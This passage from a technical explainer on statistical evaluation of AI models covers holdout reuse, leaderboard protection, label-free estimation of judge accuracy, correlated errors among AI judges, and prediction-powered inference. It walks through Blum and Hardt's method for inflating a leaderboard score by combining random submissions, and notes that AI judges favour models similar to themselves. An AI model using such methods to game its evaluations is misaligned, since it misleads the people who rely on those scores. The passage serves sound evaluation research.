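| 30 | 50 | 1,500 | 0.019 |
| 30 | 500 | 15,000 | 0.015 |

With three suites, asking ten times as many questions hardly reduces the uncertainty, because nearly all of it comes from the choice of suites. Spreading the original 1,500 questions over 30 suites would cut the standard error by more than half.

A standard error based only on the number of questions would be √(0.25/1,500) ≈ 0.013, nearly four times too small. Three suites are also too few to estimate σₛ well. If suite effects are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for σₛ runs from about half to six times the estimate.

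The formula also applies to the gap between X's and Y's scores. In that case, σₛ measures how much the gap varies from suite to suite. This can be much smaller than the variation in either model's score, because a suite that is equally hard for both models lowers both scores without changing the gap.

The suite term disappears if the company cares only about the average over these particular suites, for example because it writes three kinds of letter and has one suite for each. The standard error then falls to 0.013, and ten times as many questions would reduce it to 0.004. If the company writes six kinds of letter and has suites for a random three of them, the suite term is half its usual size and the standard error is about 0.035.

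The formula assumes the suites are independent draws from the population of interest. Three suites built from the same question bank provide less information than three independent ones. Adding suites also doesn't help if they all test the wrong skill.

### Reusing one test set

A suite can also become less informative because people keep using it to make decisions. A *holdout* is a test set kept apart from training data. The error bars on its scores are correct if the model under test doesn't depend on the holdout. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that this independence fails once someone uses earlier scores to decide what to test next.

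Testing many models is fairly harmless if the company chooses them all in advance. For k models and n questions, the chance that any score is off by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). With 4,000 questions, one model's score is within 2.2 percentage points of its true value with at least 95% probability. With 1,000 models, all the scores are within 3.6 points of their true values with the same probability.

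Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how feedback breaks this guarantee. Someone could submit 1,000 random answer sheets to a yes-or-no test of 4,000 questions, keep the roughly 500 that score at least 50%, and combine them by majority vote on each question. On average, these sheets do slightly better than chance on this test, and the vote adds up their small advantages. The combined sheet will score about 61%, although its accuracy on new questions is still 50%.

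The excess in this attack grows in proportion to √(k/n), while the error bars for models chosen in advance grow only with √(ln k / n). Few developers would attack a test this way on purpose, but a developer who keeps every prompt change that raises the score and drops every one that lowers it does something similar on a smaller scale.

Revealing less about each result limits the damage. Dwork and colleagues count the sequences of answers that the company could have received from its test. After k yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2^k such sequences, so there are at most 2^k models it could test next. The chance of a badly misleading result is therefore at most 2^k times what it would be on a fresh test.

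With 500 claims, the chance that a fresh test is off by more than 10 percentage points is at most 0.009%. This limit rises to 0.3% after five yes-or-no answers and to 9% after ten. With C's 150 claims, the limit is already 10% for the first test.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* is a rule for publishing scores on a leaderboard. It compares each new submission's score with the best score published so far. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. A slightly better model and a slightly worse one get the same reply, so submitters can't learn from small fluctuations.

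The proof uses the same kind of counting. With a margin of 0.05, the best score can improve only about 20 times, however many submissions there are. The possible histories differ only in when those improvements happened and what the scores were, so there are far fewer than if every submission received its own score. The Ladder's error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions, and no method can guarantee an error of lower order than (log k / n)^(1/2).

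This guarantee is loose at ordinary sizes. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, it ensures only that the published best score is within about 22 percentage points of the truth. The Ladder did much better in Blum and Hardt's experiments, which used 4,000 hidden answers and a version of the attack adapted to the Ladder. The ordinary leaderboard soon showed a large false improvement, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce among that many random submissions. The version of the Ladder tested there needs no preset margin and publishes a new score only if the improvement is larger than the standard error of the difference between the two submissions.

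The Ladder is weaker against someone with many accounts if each account has its own record. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed for a given error grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt's alternative keeps one record for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, and doesn't rely on teams having only one account.

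The *reusable holdout* of Dwork and colleagues is meant for people who have both practice data and locked test data. Suppose the company tunes prompts on 250 verified claims and locks away another 250. For each prompt, software compares the scores on the two sets:

1. If they differ by less than a threshold, for example 4 percentage points, it returns the practice score.
2. If they differ by more, it returns the locked score with a little random noise and uses up one unit of a fixed budget.
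3. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The software also adds noise to the threshold, so that nobody can work out the locked score from which answer it returns. If a prompt scores 88% on the practice claims and 87% on the locked ones, the company will usually see 88%. If it scores 93% and 84%, the company will usually see something near 84% and learn that it has overfitted.

Checks that don't overfit use up almost none of the budget, so the number of questions the company can ask may grow exponentially with the size of the locked set. The number of times it may overfit grows at most with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) aims to remove this limit for a similar method.

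The constants in the proof make the formal guarantee unusable for the company. The theorem requires about 14 million locked claims to answer 100 questions to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, while allowing for ten cases of overfitting. Dwork and colleagues chose simple constants over tight ones, so the true requirement is probably much lower. With 250 claims, the company can still use the procedure as a sensible precaution, but without the formal guarantee.

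Overfitting from reuse may be mild in practice. Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to rerun a Kaggle photo-quality competition with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. Scores on the public leaderboard were close to those on a larger hidden set, and the Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. Blum and Hardt suggest that people often use a test only to see whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best, which reveals about as little as the Ladder does.

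That result comes from one competition, in which the teams never saw the answers. Neither the Ladder nor the reusable holdout protects against contamination, which can raise a model's score on its first submission.

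## What agreement between evaluators can show without verified outcomes

Bayesian updates and Hedge both need verified outcomes, and the insurance company has few. But it can run its evaluators on as many cases as it likes and count how often their verdicts match. Under strict assumptions, it can work out each evaluator's accuracy from those counts alone.

### Accuracy from three agreement rates

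Suppose the company runs A (the multiple-choice suite), B (the AI judge) and C (the fact checklist) on several hundred pairs of models. Each evaluator picks the better model in each pair, and nobody checks which one really is better. Their verdicts match at these rates:

- A and B: 0.74
- A and C: 0.66
- B and C: 0.62

The calculation assumes that the model listed first is better in half of the pairs, and that each evaluator is equally accurate whichever model is better. It also assumes that the evaluators' errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely.

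Two evaluators agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p and q, they agree at a rate of pq + (1−p)(1−q). Let an evaluator's *edge* be twice its accuracy minus one, which is 0 for a coin and 1 for a perfect evaluator. The agreement formula then simplifies to:

2 × agreement − 1 = (edge of one evaluator) × (edge of the other)

The three products are 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third leaves A's edge squared:

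(edge of A)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

A's edge is therefore 0.8 and its accuracy is 0.9. The same steps give 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C.

With 500 independent pairs, the standard error of A's estimated accuracy is about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if the company had verified all 500. Unverified pairs are cheap, so the company could reduce this error by running more of them.

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) gives a version for any number of evaluators that also works when one answer is more common than the other. Raw agreement is misleading in that case. If 90% of letters are good, two checks that pass nearly everything will almost always agree, even if neither can recognise a bad letter. The paper instead uses covariances, which measure agreement beyond what the evaluators' overall pass rates would produce.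 These are enough to rank the evaluators. To get their accuracies, the company also needs to know how common good letters are. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) shows how to estimate this from three-way patterns of agreement.

### The Dawid–Skene model

A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the best-known method of this kind in 1979. Their model gives every case an unknown right answer and every evaluator its own error rates, which can differ from one answer to another. It assumes that evaluators make mistakes independently once the right answer is fixed. Software usually fits the model as follows:

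1. Guess the right answer to each case, often by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate each evaluator's error rates.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each answer in every case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Step 3 gives accurate evaluators more weight. Suppose A, B and C have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and A picks X while B and C pick Y. The odds in favour of Y are (0.8/0.2) × (0.7/0.3) to (0.9/0.1), or 9.3 to 9. B and C together only just outweigh A, and the probability that Y is better is 51%.

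The estimates fit the verdicts better after each round, but Parisi and colleagues warn that the procedure often converges to a solution that is not the best overall. The initial guess can therefore affect the result.

### When evaluators share errors

B and C both examine letters, and both may be biased toward long ones, since a longer letter tends to contain more of the listed facts. Suppose this bias makes both wrong on 15% of pairs, instead of the 6% expected if their errors were independent. Their accuracies are still 0.8 and 0.7, but they now agree 80% of the time.

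| Evaluator | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when B and C share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

A, the best evaluator, now ranks last. The formula counts the extra agreement between B and C as evidence of skill and A's disagreements with them as A's mistakes. If the company weighted votes by these estimates, B would outweigh A and C together. The company would then always follow B and be right 80% of the time, although A is right 90% of the time.

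With only three evaluators, the company cannot test the assumptions, because it needs all three agreement rates to estimate the three unknown accuracies. A fourth evaluator, D, would help if its errors were independent of the others'. The company could then estimate A's accuracy from A, B and D, or from A, C and D, and both would give 0.90. Only the calculation that uses B and C together would give 0.75, which points to the problem. But if all four evaluators shared the same bias to a similar degree, the estimates could match and still be wrong.

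The Dawid–Skene model sometimes improves on a majority vote and sometimes does much worse. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on six datasets with human labels, using 11 to 20 small AI judges. Dawid–Skene was more accurate on three datasets and less accurate on the other three. In the worst case, it was right 55% of the time, compared with 70% for the majority vote.

### When most evaluators are wrong

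Evaluators with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would also produce the original agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62%, because evaluators that are usually wrong can agree with each other as often as evaluators that are usually right. A's edge could therefore be 0.8 or −0.8, since both have the same square. Jaffe and colleagues rule out this second solution by assuming that more than half of the evaluators are better than guessing.

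That is usually reasonable for a whole set of cases, but it can fail for the cases that matter most. If most judges prefer long letters, most may be wrong whenever the shorter letter is better.

A larger pool can split into groups. Suppose two evaluators pick the better model 90% of the time, and three others pick the model with longer letters 95% of the time. If length has nothing to do with quality, the first two agree with each other 82% of the time, the other three agree with each other about 90% of the time, and evaluators from different groups agree half the time. These rates show the company that there are two groups, but not which one tracks quality. The group that tracks length is larger, and it also looks more reliable because its members agree more often. Parisi and colleagues analyse such groups, which they call cartels, and show that their method works despite a cartel only if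 the cartel is small enough.

Disagreement between evaluators limits how accurate they can be on average, whether or not their errors are independent. When A, B and C don't all pick the same model, at least one of them is wrong. With the original agreement rates, this happens on 49% of pairs, so their average accuracy can't exceed 1 − 0.49/3, or about 84%. There is no matching lower limit, because all three could be wrong whenever they agree.

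Corrada-Emmanuel's *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) describes an alarm that goes off when no possible answer key would let every judge meet a required standard. The principle is sound, but the worked example appears to be mistaken. In it, GPT-4 and a panel of people each grade 25 comparisons as a win for the first answer, a win for the second or a tie. The paper concludes that they can't both be right more than half the time in each of the three categories, but they could be if the true results were 7 wins for the first answer, 13 for the second and 5 ties. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) notes a more basic limit, that logic alone can never detect a mistake on which everyone agrees.

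### How often AI models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and those of 349 models to another 12,032. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second, compared with the 33% and 13% expected if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Part of the difference arises because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but the errors are still not independent.

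More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend, and also found that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. Kim and colleagues show one way this can happen. When they used a strong model as the judge and treated its answers as the answer key, mistakes that other models shared with it counted as correct. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company.

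Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how shared errors affect a panel of AI judges. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets, mostly by deciding whether one sentence follows from another. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. It would have been about 0.06 if item difficulty were the only reason their errors were correlated.

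For k judges with an average error correlation of r, the number of independent votes that would carry about as much information is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k−1) × r)

For Kohli's panel, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2. Adding judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

On the main dataset, the nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though nobody could have identified that judge without labels. All nine judges agreed on 319 items of the main dataset and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

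Choosing judges from different developers did not prevent correlated errors, since the two judges in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. People disagreed about many of these items too, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges provided only as much information as 2.7 independent votes.

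Asking one judge several times adds even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled repeated verdicts from the same judges on 419 deliberately tricky comparisons. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest judge's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Different models can also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 among three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions. It cites earlier work that typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

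The table applies the formula to each study:

| Panel | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: 9 judges, three datasets | 0.33 to 0.39 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| Kohli: 9 judges, choosing the better of two answers | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint*: 3 forecasting models | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Yang and colleagues: 5 votes from one MiniMax judge | 0.66 to 0.71 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Yang and colleagues: 5 votes from one Qwen3 judge | 0.94 to 0.97 | about 1.0 |

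In the example with A, B and C, the errors of B and C have a correlation of 0.49. Kohli found correlations of up to 0.60 between pairs of judges, so the example is realistic.

### Recent methods that need no labels

BT-σ, from Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, estimates the quality of the answers and the reliability of the judges together. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a score and the chance that it beats another depends on the gap between their scores. BT-σ adds a number σ for each judge:

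P(judge k prefers answer i to answer j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/σₖ)

When two answers' scores differ by 1, a judge with σ = 0.5 prefers the better answer with 88% probability, and a judge with σ = 2 with only 62%. Software finds the scores and σ values that best fit all the judges' probabilities, so judges with a large σ influence the scores less.

Qian and colleagues tested this on news summaries with eight small open-weight judges. The average rank correlation with human scores was 0.452 when they averaged the judges' probabilities, 0.494 with a Bradley–Terry model that treated all judges alike, and 0.505 with BT-σ. BT-σ did only slightly better than the best single judge, which reached 0.504, but it didn't need labels to identify the best judge.

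The σ values reflect consistency more than accuracy. Across the eight judges, 1/σ correlated at 0.72 with how often a judge agreed with people, but at 0.90 with how well it avoided cycles, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A judge that always picks the longer letter never produces a cycle, even if the shorter one is better. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without labels, nobody can tell a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority.

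Zhao and colleagues designed CARE to separate quality from biases that several judges share, such as a preference for long answers. It estimates a few hidden influences that explain why the judges' scores move together, and normally treats the strongest one as quality. On five of the six datasets where Dawid–Skene had mixed results, the version of CARE designed for such data beat every older method. But if length influenced the scores more than quality did, CARE would treat length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when this is a risk.

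SCUR, the method that *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* proposes for finding a panel's doubtful verdicts, combines three warning signs:

- *Uncertainty*: the panel's average probability, as predicted by a statistical model of the judges, is close to 50%.
- *Mismatch*: judges are unsure, or their probabilities differ from what the other judges' responses would predict.
- *Sensitivity*: probabilities change when someone swaps the order of the answers or rewords the instructions.

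Each sign becomes a percentile among other unlabelled cases, between 0 and 1. With percentiles u, m and s, the risk score is 1 − [(1−u)(1−m)(1−s)]^(1/3), so a single percentile close to 1 is enough to make the score high. In one case, every judge picked the same wrong answer, but the risk score was 0.97 because the verdict was unusually sensitive to the order of the answers.

Across five benchmarks, the panels' majority votes were wrong 27% of the time on average. Keeping only the half of the verdicts that SCUR ranked safest reduced this to 14.7%. A simpler method, keeping the half where the judges' average probability was furthest from 50%, achieved most of that gain, with an error rate of 17.4%. SCUR ranks verdicts but doesn't estimate how many are wrong. The error rate in the safest half ranged from 6% on one benchmark to 24% on another, and a company without labels wouldn't know which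 figure was closer to its own error rate.

de Wynter (2026), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, tests a single evaluator by challenging it. The evaluator labels a case using a rubric and then has to produce a similar case that deserves the same label. A verifier, which can be a program or another AI model, picks one of two checks at random. One compares the parts of the two cases that meet each criterion, and the other compares their overall results on the rubric. By de Wynter's calculation, an evaluator that is bluffing survives r rounds with a probability of (1/4)^r, which is 1.6% for three rounds.

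de Wynter tried this on chatbot answers in West Frisian, a language with very little labelled data. GPT-4.1 served as both evaluator and verifier. On a task where its labels were 76% accurate, it passed the challenges for about 87% of the cases. On another task, where it was no better than guessing, it passed for about 1%. The test was not entirely free of labels, because de Wynter first used labelled cases to choose the prompts.

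Passing also doesn't guarantee high accuracy. In a simpler experiment with strings of zeros and ones, a decision tree passed every challenge although it was right only 62% of the time. The method can show that an evaluator can't apply a rubric, but not whether the rubric describes a good letter.

### Testing the assumptions with a few labels

Each method replaces verified outcomes with an assumption, and the company can test that assumption on a small number of cases.

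| Method | Assumption | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Three-evaluator formula, Dawid–Skene | Errors are independent and most evaluators beat guessing | Verify cases where two evaluators outvote the third |
| BT-σ | The ranking that consistent judges share reflects quality | Compare each judge's σ with its accuracy on verified pairs |
| CARE | The strongest shared influence on scores is quality | Verify pairs in which the better-rated letter is much longer |
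| SCUR | Wrong verdicts usually come with a warning sign | Verify a random sample of verdicts rated safe |
| de Wynter's challenges | The rubric describes what the company wants | Have staff grade letters with and without the rubric |

These tests need far fewer verified cases if the company chooses the right ones. When B and C share errors, they outvote A on 20% of pairs. The faulty estimates (0.75, 0.97 and 0.82) imply that B and C are right in 98% of those cases, but the true figure is about 33%. Verifying ten of them would probably be enough to show that the estimates are wrong, because the company would expect to find B and C right about three times instead of about ten.

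Telling a mostly right majority from a mostly wrong one takes even fewer labels. If three evaluators err independently, their majority is right on 90% of pairs when their accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but on only 10% when they are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Five randomly chosen verified pairs would identify which case holds more than 99% of the time.

Measuring how strongly errors correlate takes more work. Kohli's estimate of the number of effective votes became stable once it used about 200 labelled items. Reading 200 pairs of letters would take staff nearly 70 hours. That is less than half the time needed to verify one comparison between two models, but it would leave out A.

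Checking a small sample of unanimous verdicts can also reveal mistakes that every judge shares. If 9.1% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, as in Kohli's panel, a random sample of 50 of them would contain at least one mistake more than 99% of the time.

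## Combining an automated judge with a small verified sample

The insurance company can have B, the AI judge, grade thousands of letters, have claims staff grade a few hundred of the same letters, and use the differences between the two sets of grades to correct B's average.

### How a judge can reverse the order of two models

Suppose B now grades each letter as a pass or a fail. If claims staff read everything, they would pass 50% of X's letters and 55% of Y's. B passes 90% of the letters that staff would pass, whichever model wrote them. But it also passes 30% of X's bad letters and only 20% of Y's, perhaps because X's bad letters are more fluent. B therefore reports these pass rates:

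- X: 0.50 × 90% + 0.50 × 30% = 60%
- Y: 0.55 × 90% + 0.45 × 20% = 58.5%

B puts X ahead, although Y is better. Grading more letters makes the company more likely to pick X, and with 10,000 letters per model it would do so about 98% of the time.

B's verdicts match the staff's on 80% of X's letters and 85.5% of Y's. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that agreement rates like these don't guarantee a correct ranking. A judge that agrees with the verified outcome 80% of the time can overstate or understate a model's score by up to 20 points, so it could rank two models in the wrong order even if they differ by nearly 40 points. To guarantee the order of models only a point or two apart, a judge would have to agree with the verified outcome more than 99% of the time on each of them.

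The problem can be severe when the models are better than the judge. Suppose the judge's answers to yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key, and each model gets right everything the judge does, plus some other questions. Every extra right answer then counts as a mistake. If the judge is right 80% of the time, a model that is right 85% of the time scores 95%, and a model that is right 95% of the time scores 85%. Real models also miss some questions the judge gets right, but when Dorner and colleagues used answers from Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, as the key to the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the ranking of ten leading models changed a great deal.

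*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that no method using only the judge's scores can reliably identify the better model. Suppose staff would score letters from 0 to 1, and B gives half of each model's letters a 1 and the other half a 0. In one case, staff would give X's letters 1.0 where B gives 1 and 0.2 where B gives 0, and would give Y's letters 0.8 and 0. X then averages 0.6 and Y averages 0.4. In the other case, the two models' staff scores are swapped. B's scores are the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only those scores must pick the worse model at least half the time in one of them.

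The second part of the theorem concerns audits that aren't random. Suppose B's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and staff check every letter in the top half but only one in ten in the bottom half. Staff agree exactly with B about X's letters, which average 0.5. They give Y's letters full marks when B scores them low and 0.25 on average when B scores them high, so Y averages 0.625. Most of the checked letters come from the top half, so the plain averages of the checked letters are about 0.70 for X and 0.32 for Y. Checking more letters in the same way would not correct this reversed ranking.

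The company can fix this by dividing each checked result by the probability of checking it, as in Exp3. This restores the correct averages of 0.5 and 0.625, but only if the company chooses the probabilities itself, records them and never sets one to zero.

### Prediction-powered inference

A model's true pass rate equals B's pass rate plus the average difference between the staff's verdict and B's. The company can measure B's pass rate cheaply on a large number of letters. It needs staff only for the difference, which it can estimate from a small random sample:

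estimate = B's average on the unverified letters + average of (staff verdict − B's verdict) on the verified letters

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 under the name *prediction-powered inference*. An essentially equivalent method from 2018 reduced the number of human labels needed by only about 10%, according to Dorner and colleagues, because the automatic measures of the time were poor.

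Suppose B passes 60% of 10,000 unverified letters from X. Staff check another 200 and pass 53% of them, while B passes 63% of the same 200. The average difference is −10 points, so the estimate is 60% − 10% = 50%. The staff's verdicts alone would have given 53%, but the 200 letters appear slightly better than the rest, because B passed more of them, and the formula corrects for that.

B's bias cancels out on average, however large it is, because it raises the first term and lowers the second by the same amount. What remains is chance. With N unverified and n verified letters, the estimate's variance is:

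variance of B's verdicts / N + variance of (staff verdict − B's verdict) / n

The first term is tiny when N is large. The second is small if B usually agrees with staff, but a poor judge can make it larger than the variance of the staff's verdicts alone. If B passed half of the letters at random, the second term would be twice as large for X, and the company would do better to ignore B.

A tuning parameter, λ, prevents this by setting how much the estimate relies on the judge:

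estimate = λ × (B's average on the unverified letters) + average of (staff verdict − λ × B's verdict) on the verified letters

With λ = 0, this is the plain average of the staff's verdicts, and with λ = 1 it is the original formula. Bias still cancels out for any fixed λ, so the company can choose the value that gives the smallest variance:

λ = covariance of the two verdicts / ((1 + n/N) × variance of B's verdicts)

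For X, the covariance is 0.15 and the variance of B's verdicts is 0.24, so λ is about 0.61. The estimate in the example becomes 53% − 0.61 × 3% ≈ 51%. In practice, the company has to estimate λ from the verified letters too.

The table compares four methods, with 200 verified and 10,000 unverified letters per model drawn from separate claims:

| Method | Standard error for X | Chance of ranking Y above X |
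|---|---|---|
| B alone | 0.5 points | 2% |
| Staff alone | 3.5 points | 84% |
| Both, λ = 1 | 3.1 points | 89% |
| Both, best λ | 2.8 points | 91% |

B alone gives the most precise result and nearly always the wrong one. Combining it with staff improves on staff alone, but only moderately.

Prediction-powered inference only adds and subtracts, so a weak judge harms the estimate much less than in the win-rate formula of Gao and colleagues, and hardly at all if λ is well chosen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives the conditions under which a correction like theirs, based on a judge's error rates, has lower variance than human grading alone. These conditions depend on the error rates and the model's true score.

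### How many letters to verify

The number of letters to verify depends on how well B's verdicts predict the staff's. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) provides a sample-size calculation based on this, treating the human ratings as the quantity of interest and the judge's ratings only as an aid. For a standard error of 2 points on X, staff would have to read 625 letters without B's help, or about 390 if B also graded a very large number of other letters.

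The company must also decide how many letters B should grade. Suppose a staff check costs $10 and a verdict from B costs one cent. The variance for X is then about 0.156/n + 0.094/N, and the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to set:

n/N = √((0.156/0.094) × (0.01/10)) ≈ 0.04

Staff should therefore check about one letter for every 25 that B grades alone. Because the rule uses the square root of the price ratio, a thousandfold difference in price doesn't justify a thousandfold difference in the number of letters. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar square-root rule for a related method and applies it to its own experiment, which had trusted labels for 5% of cases. Under the rule, the optimal share was about 17%.

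### Learning how far to rely on the judge

A λ estimated from a few dozen letters can be far from the best value, and the usual error bars are only approximate for small samples. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) addresses both problems with R-AutoEval+, which tests whether a model meets a fixed standard and adjusts its reliance on the judge as verified cases arrive.

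The test works like a betting game. Suppose the company will adopt a third model, Z, only if fewer than 10% of its letters are bad. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each verified letter being good. With a bet size of 0.5:

- a good letter multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05
- a bad letter multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55

If exactly 10% of Z's letters are bad, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. The money then doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 10 units is at most 10%. The company can therefore check the total after every letter and approve Z as soon as the total reaches 10, with at most a 10% risk of approving a model that fails the standard. If only 5% of Z's letters are bad, reaching 10 takes about 140 verified letters.

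R-AutoEval+ replaces each staff verdict in this game with a corrected value, as in prediction-powered inference. It runs several games at once, each with its own λ between 0 and 1. Each λ's weight is proportional to its starting weight times the money its game has made so far, a form of exponential weighting. Games with a high λ make money faster and gain weight if the judge is useful; otherwise the weight moves towards λ = 0, which ignores the judge.

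Park and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated model that fails 10% of the time, a limit of 12% and ten unverified cases for every verified one. They tried judges that were correct 99%, 90% and 70% of the time. The table shows where the weights ended up, together with the λ that the variance formula would give:

| Judge correct | Cases judge calls failures | Share of those that are real failures | Where the weights ended up | λ with the smallest variance |
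|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10.8% | 92% | near 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 18% | 50% | near 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 70% | 34% | 21% | near 0 | 0.15 |

Only 10% of cases here are failures, so a judge that is right 90% of the time raises as many false alarms as it finds real failures. That is a reason to rely only half on it. A judge that is right 70% of the time does worse than one that passes everything, which would be right 90% of the time.

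Park and colleagues also tested the method on language models. In one experiment, they looked for the smallest compressed version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose performance on trivia questions dropped by no more than 10%. The judge was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model run at three levels of numerical precision. Choosing by the raw average of either the human labels or the judge's labels led to versions that exceeded the 10% limit, while the methods with a statistical guarantee all stayed within it.

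With the two better judges, R-AutoEval+ found smaller versions than a test that used only human labels or one that fixed λ at 1. With the worst judge, it did about as well as human labels alone, while fixing λ at 1 can do worse. The goal of the other experiment was to find the shortest prompt, out of 25, that reached a required accuracy, using 200 human-labelled cases. R-AutoEval+ found shorter prompts than both alternatives at every level of judge quality.

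The limit on wrong approvals holds for any number of verified cases and any judge, provided the unverified cases come from the same population. The guarantee of needing no more labels than the alternatives holds only when the tolerated risk of a wrong approval is very small. This is because the starting money is split among ten values of λ, which ensures only that the total is at least a tenth of what the best λ would have made with all of the money. In the worst case, the best λ would therefore have to make 100 units with all of the money instead of 10, which takes twice as many letters. If the company tolerated a risk of only one in a million, the split would require at most a sixth more letters.

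### Choosing which cases to verify

So far staff have checked a random sample, but some checks are more informative than others. B's score may show which letters it is likely to misjudge. The estimated correction has the least variance when the probability of checking a letter is proportional to the square root of the expected squared difference between B and staff.

Suppose B is wrong on 40% of long letters and 10% of short ones, and half of the letters are long. The company should check long letters twice as often, since √(0.4/0.1) = 2. It then needs about 10% fewer checks than uniform checking would to reach the same precision. A larger reduction requires a judge whose mistakes are much more concentrated.

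A common alternative is *selective evaluation with escalation*, in which the judge decides the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to people. This saves labour, but nobody corrects the judge's confident mistakes. Suppose B is confident about 80 of every 100 letters from each model. It wrongly passes 8 of X's letters and wrongly fails 2, and it wrongly passes 3 of Y's and wrongly fails 3. Even if staff judge all the other letters correctly, X scores 56% and Y 55%, and the order is wrong again. Dorner and colleagues give a similar warning about judges that abstain when unsure. The company can keep the escalation and remove the bias by also checking a random share of the confident verdicts and weighting the results to represent all of them.

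With random checks of this kind, the estimate can remain valid even when the judge is very bad. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested such a method with simulated judges. In one test all the judges gave inflated scores, in another their errors had a correlation of 0.82, and in a third they all reversed their judgement on the same 8% of cases. The error guarantees held in all three tests, and the method needed fewer human labels than the alternatives. It was also the cheapest at audit rates of 5%, 10% and 15%, with the largest relative savings at the lower rates.

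The verified sample can be much smaller still when one verified answer can score several models. Ao and colleagues tested this on 385 banking queries to be sorted by the customer's intent. They compared four combinations of model and prompt, with accuracies from 86% to 95%, and aimed to choose one within a percentage point of the best. All four gave the same answer to 338 of the queries, so only the other 47 could affect the ranking.

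| Which queries people label | Average number of labels | Total cost, including model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries from all 385 | 222 | 237 |
| Random queries from the 47 disputed ones | 28 | 43 |
| Disputed queries, chosen adaptively | 24 | 39 |

Most of the reduction in labels came from skipping unanimous queries. Adaptively choosing which other queries to label, with help from the models' confidence scores, reduced the remaining number of labels by less than 9%.

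The insurance company can use this to audit A, its multiple-choice suite. If X and Y tick the same option on 850 of the 1,000 questions, staff can learn which model scores higher by checking the answer key for only the other 150. To estimate the models' actual scores, they would also have to check a sample of the 850. This method doesn't work for letters, because X and Y never write identical ones, so staff have to read each letter separately.

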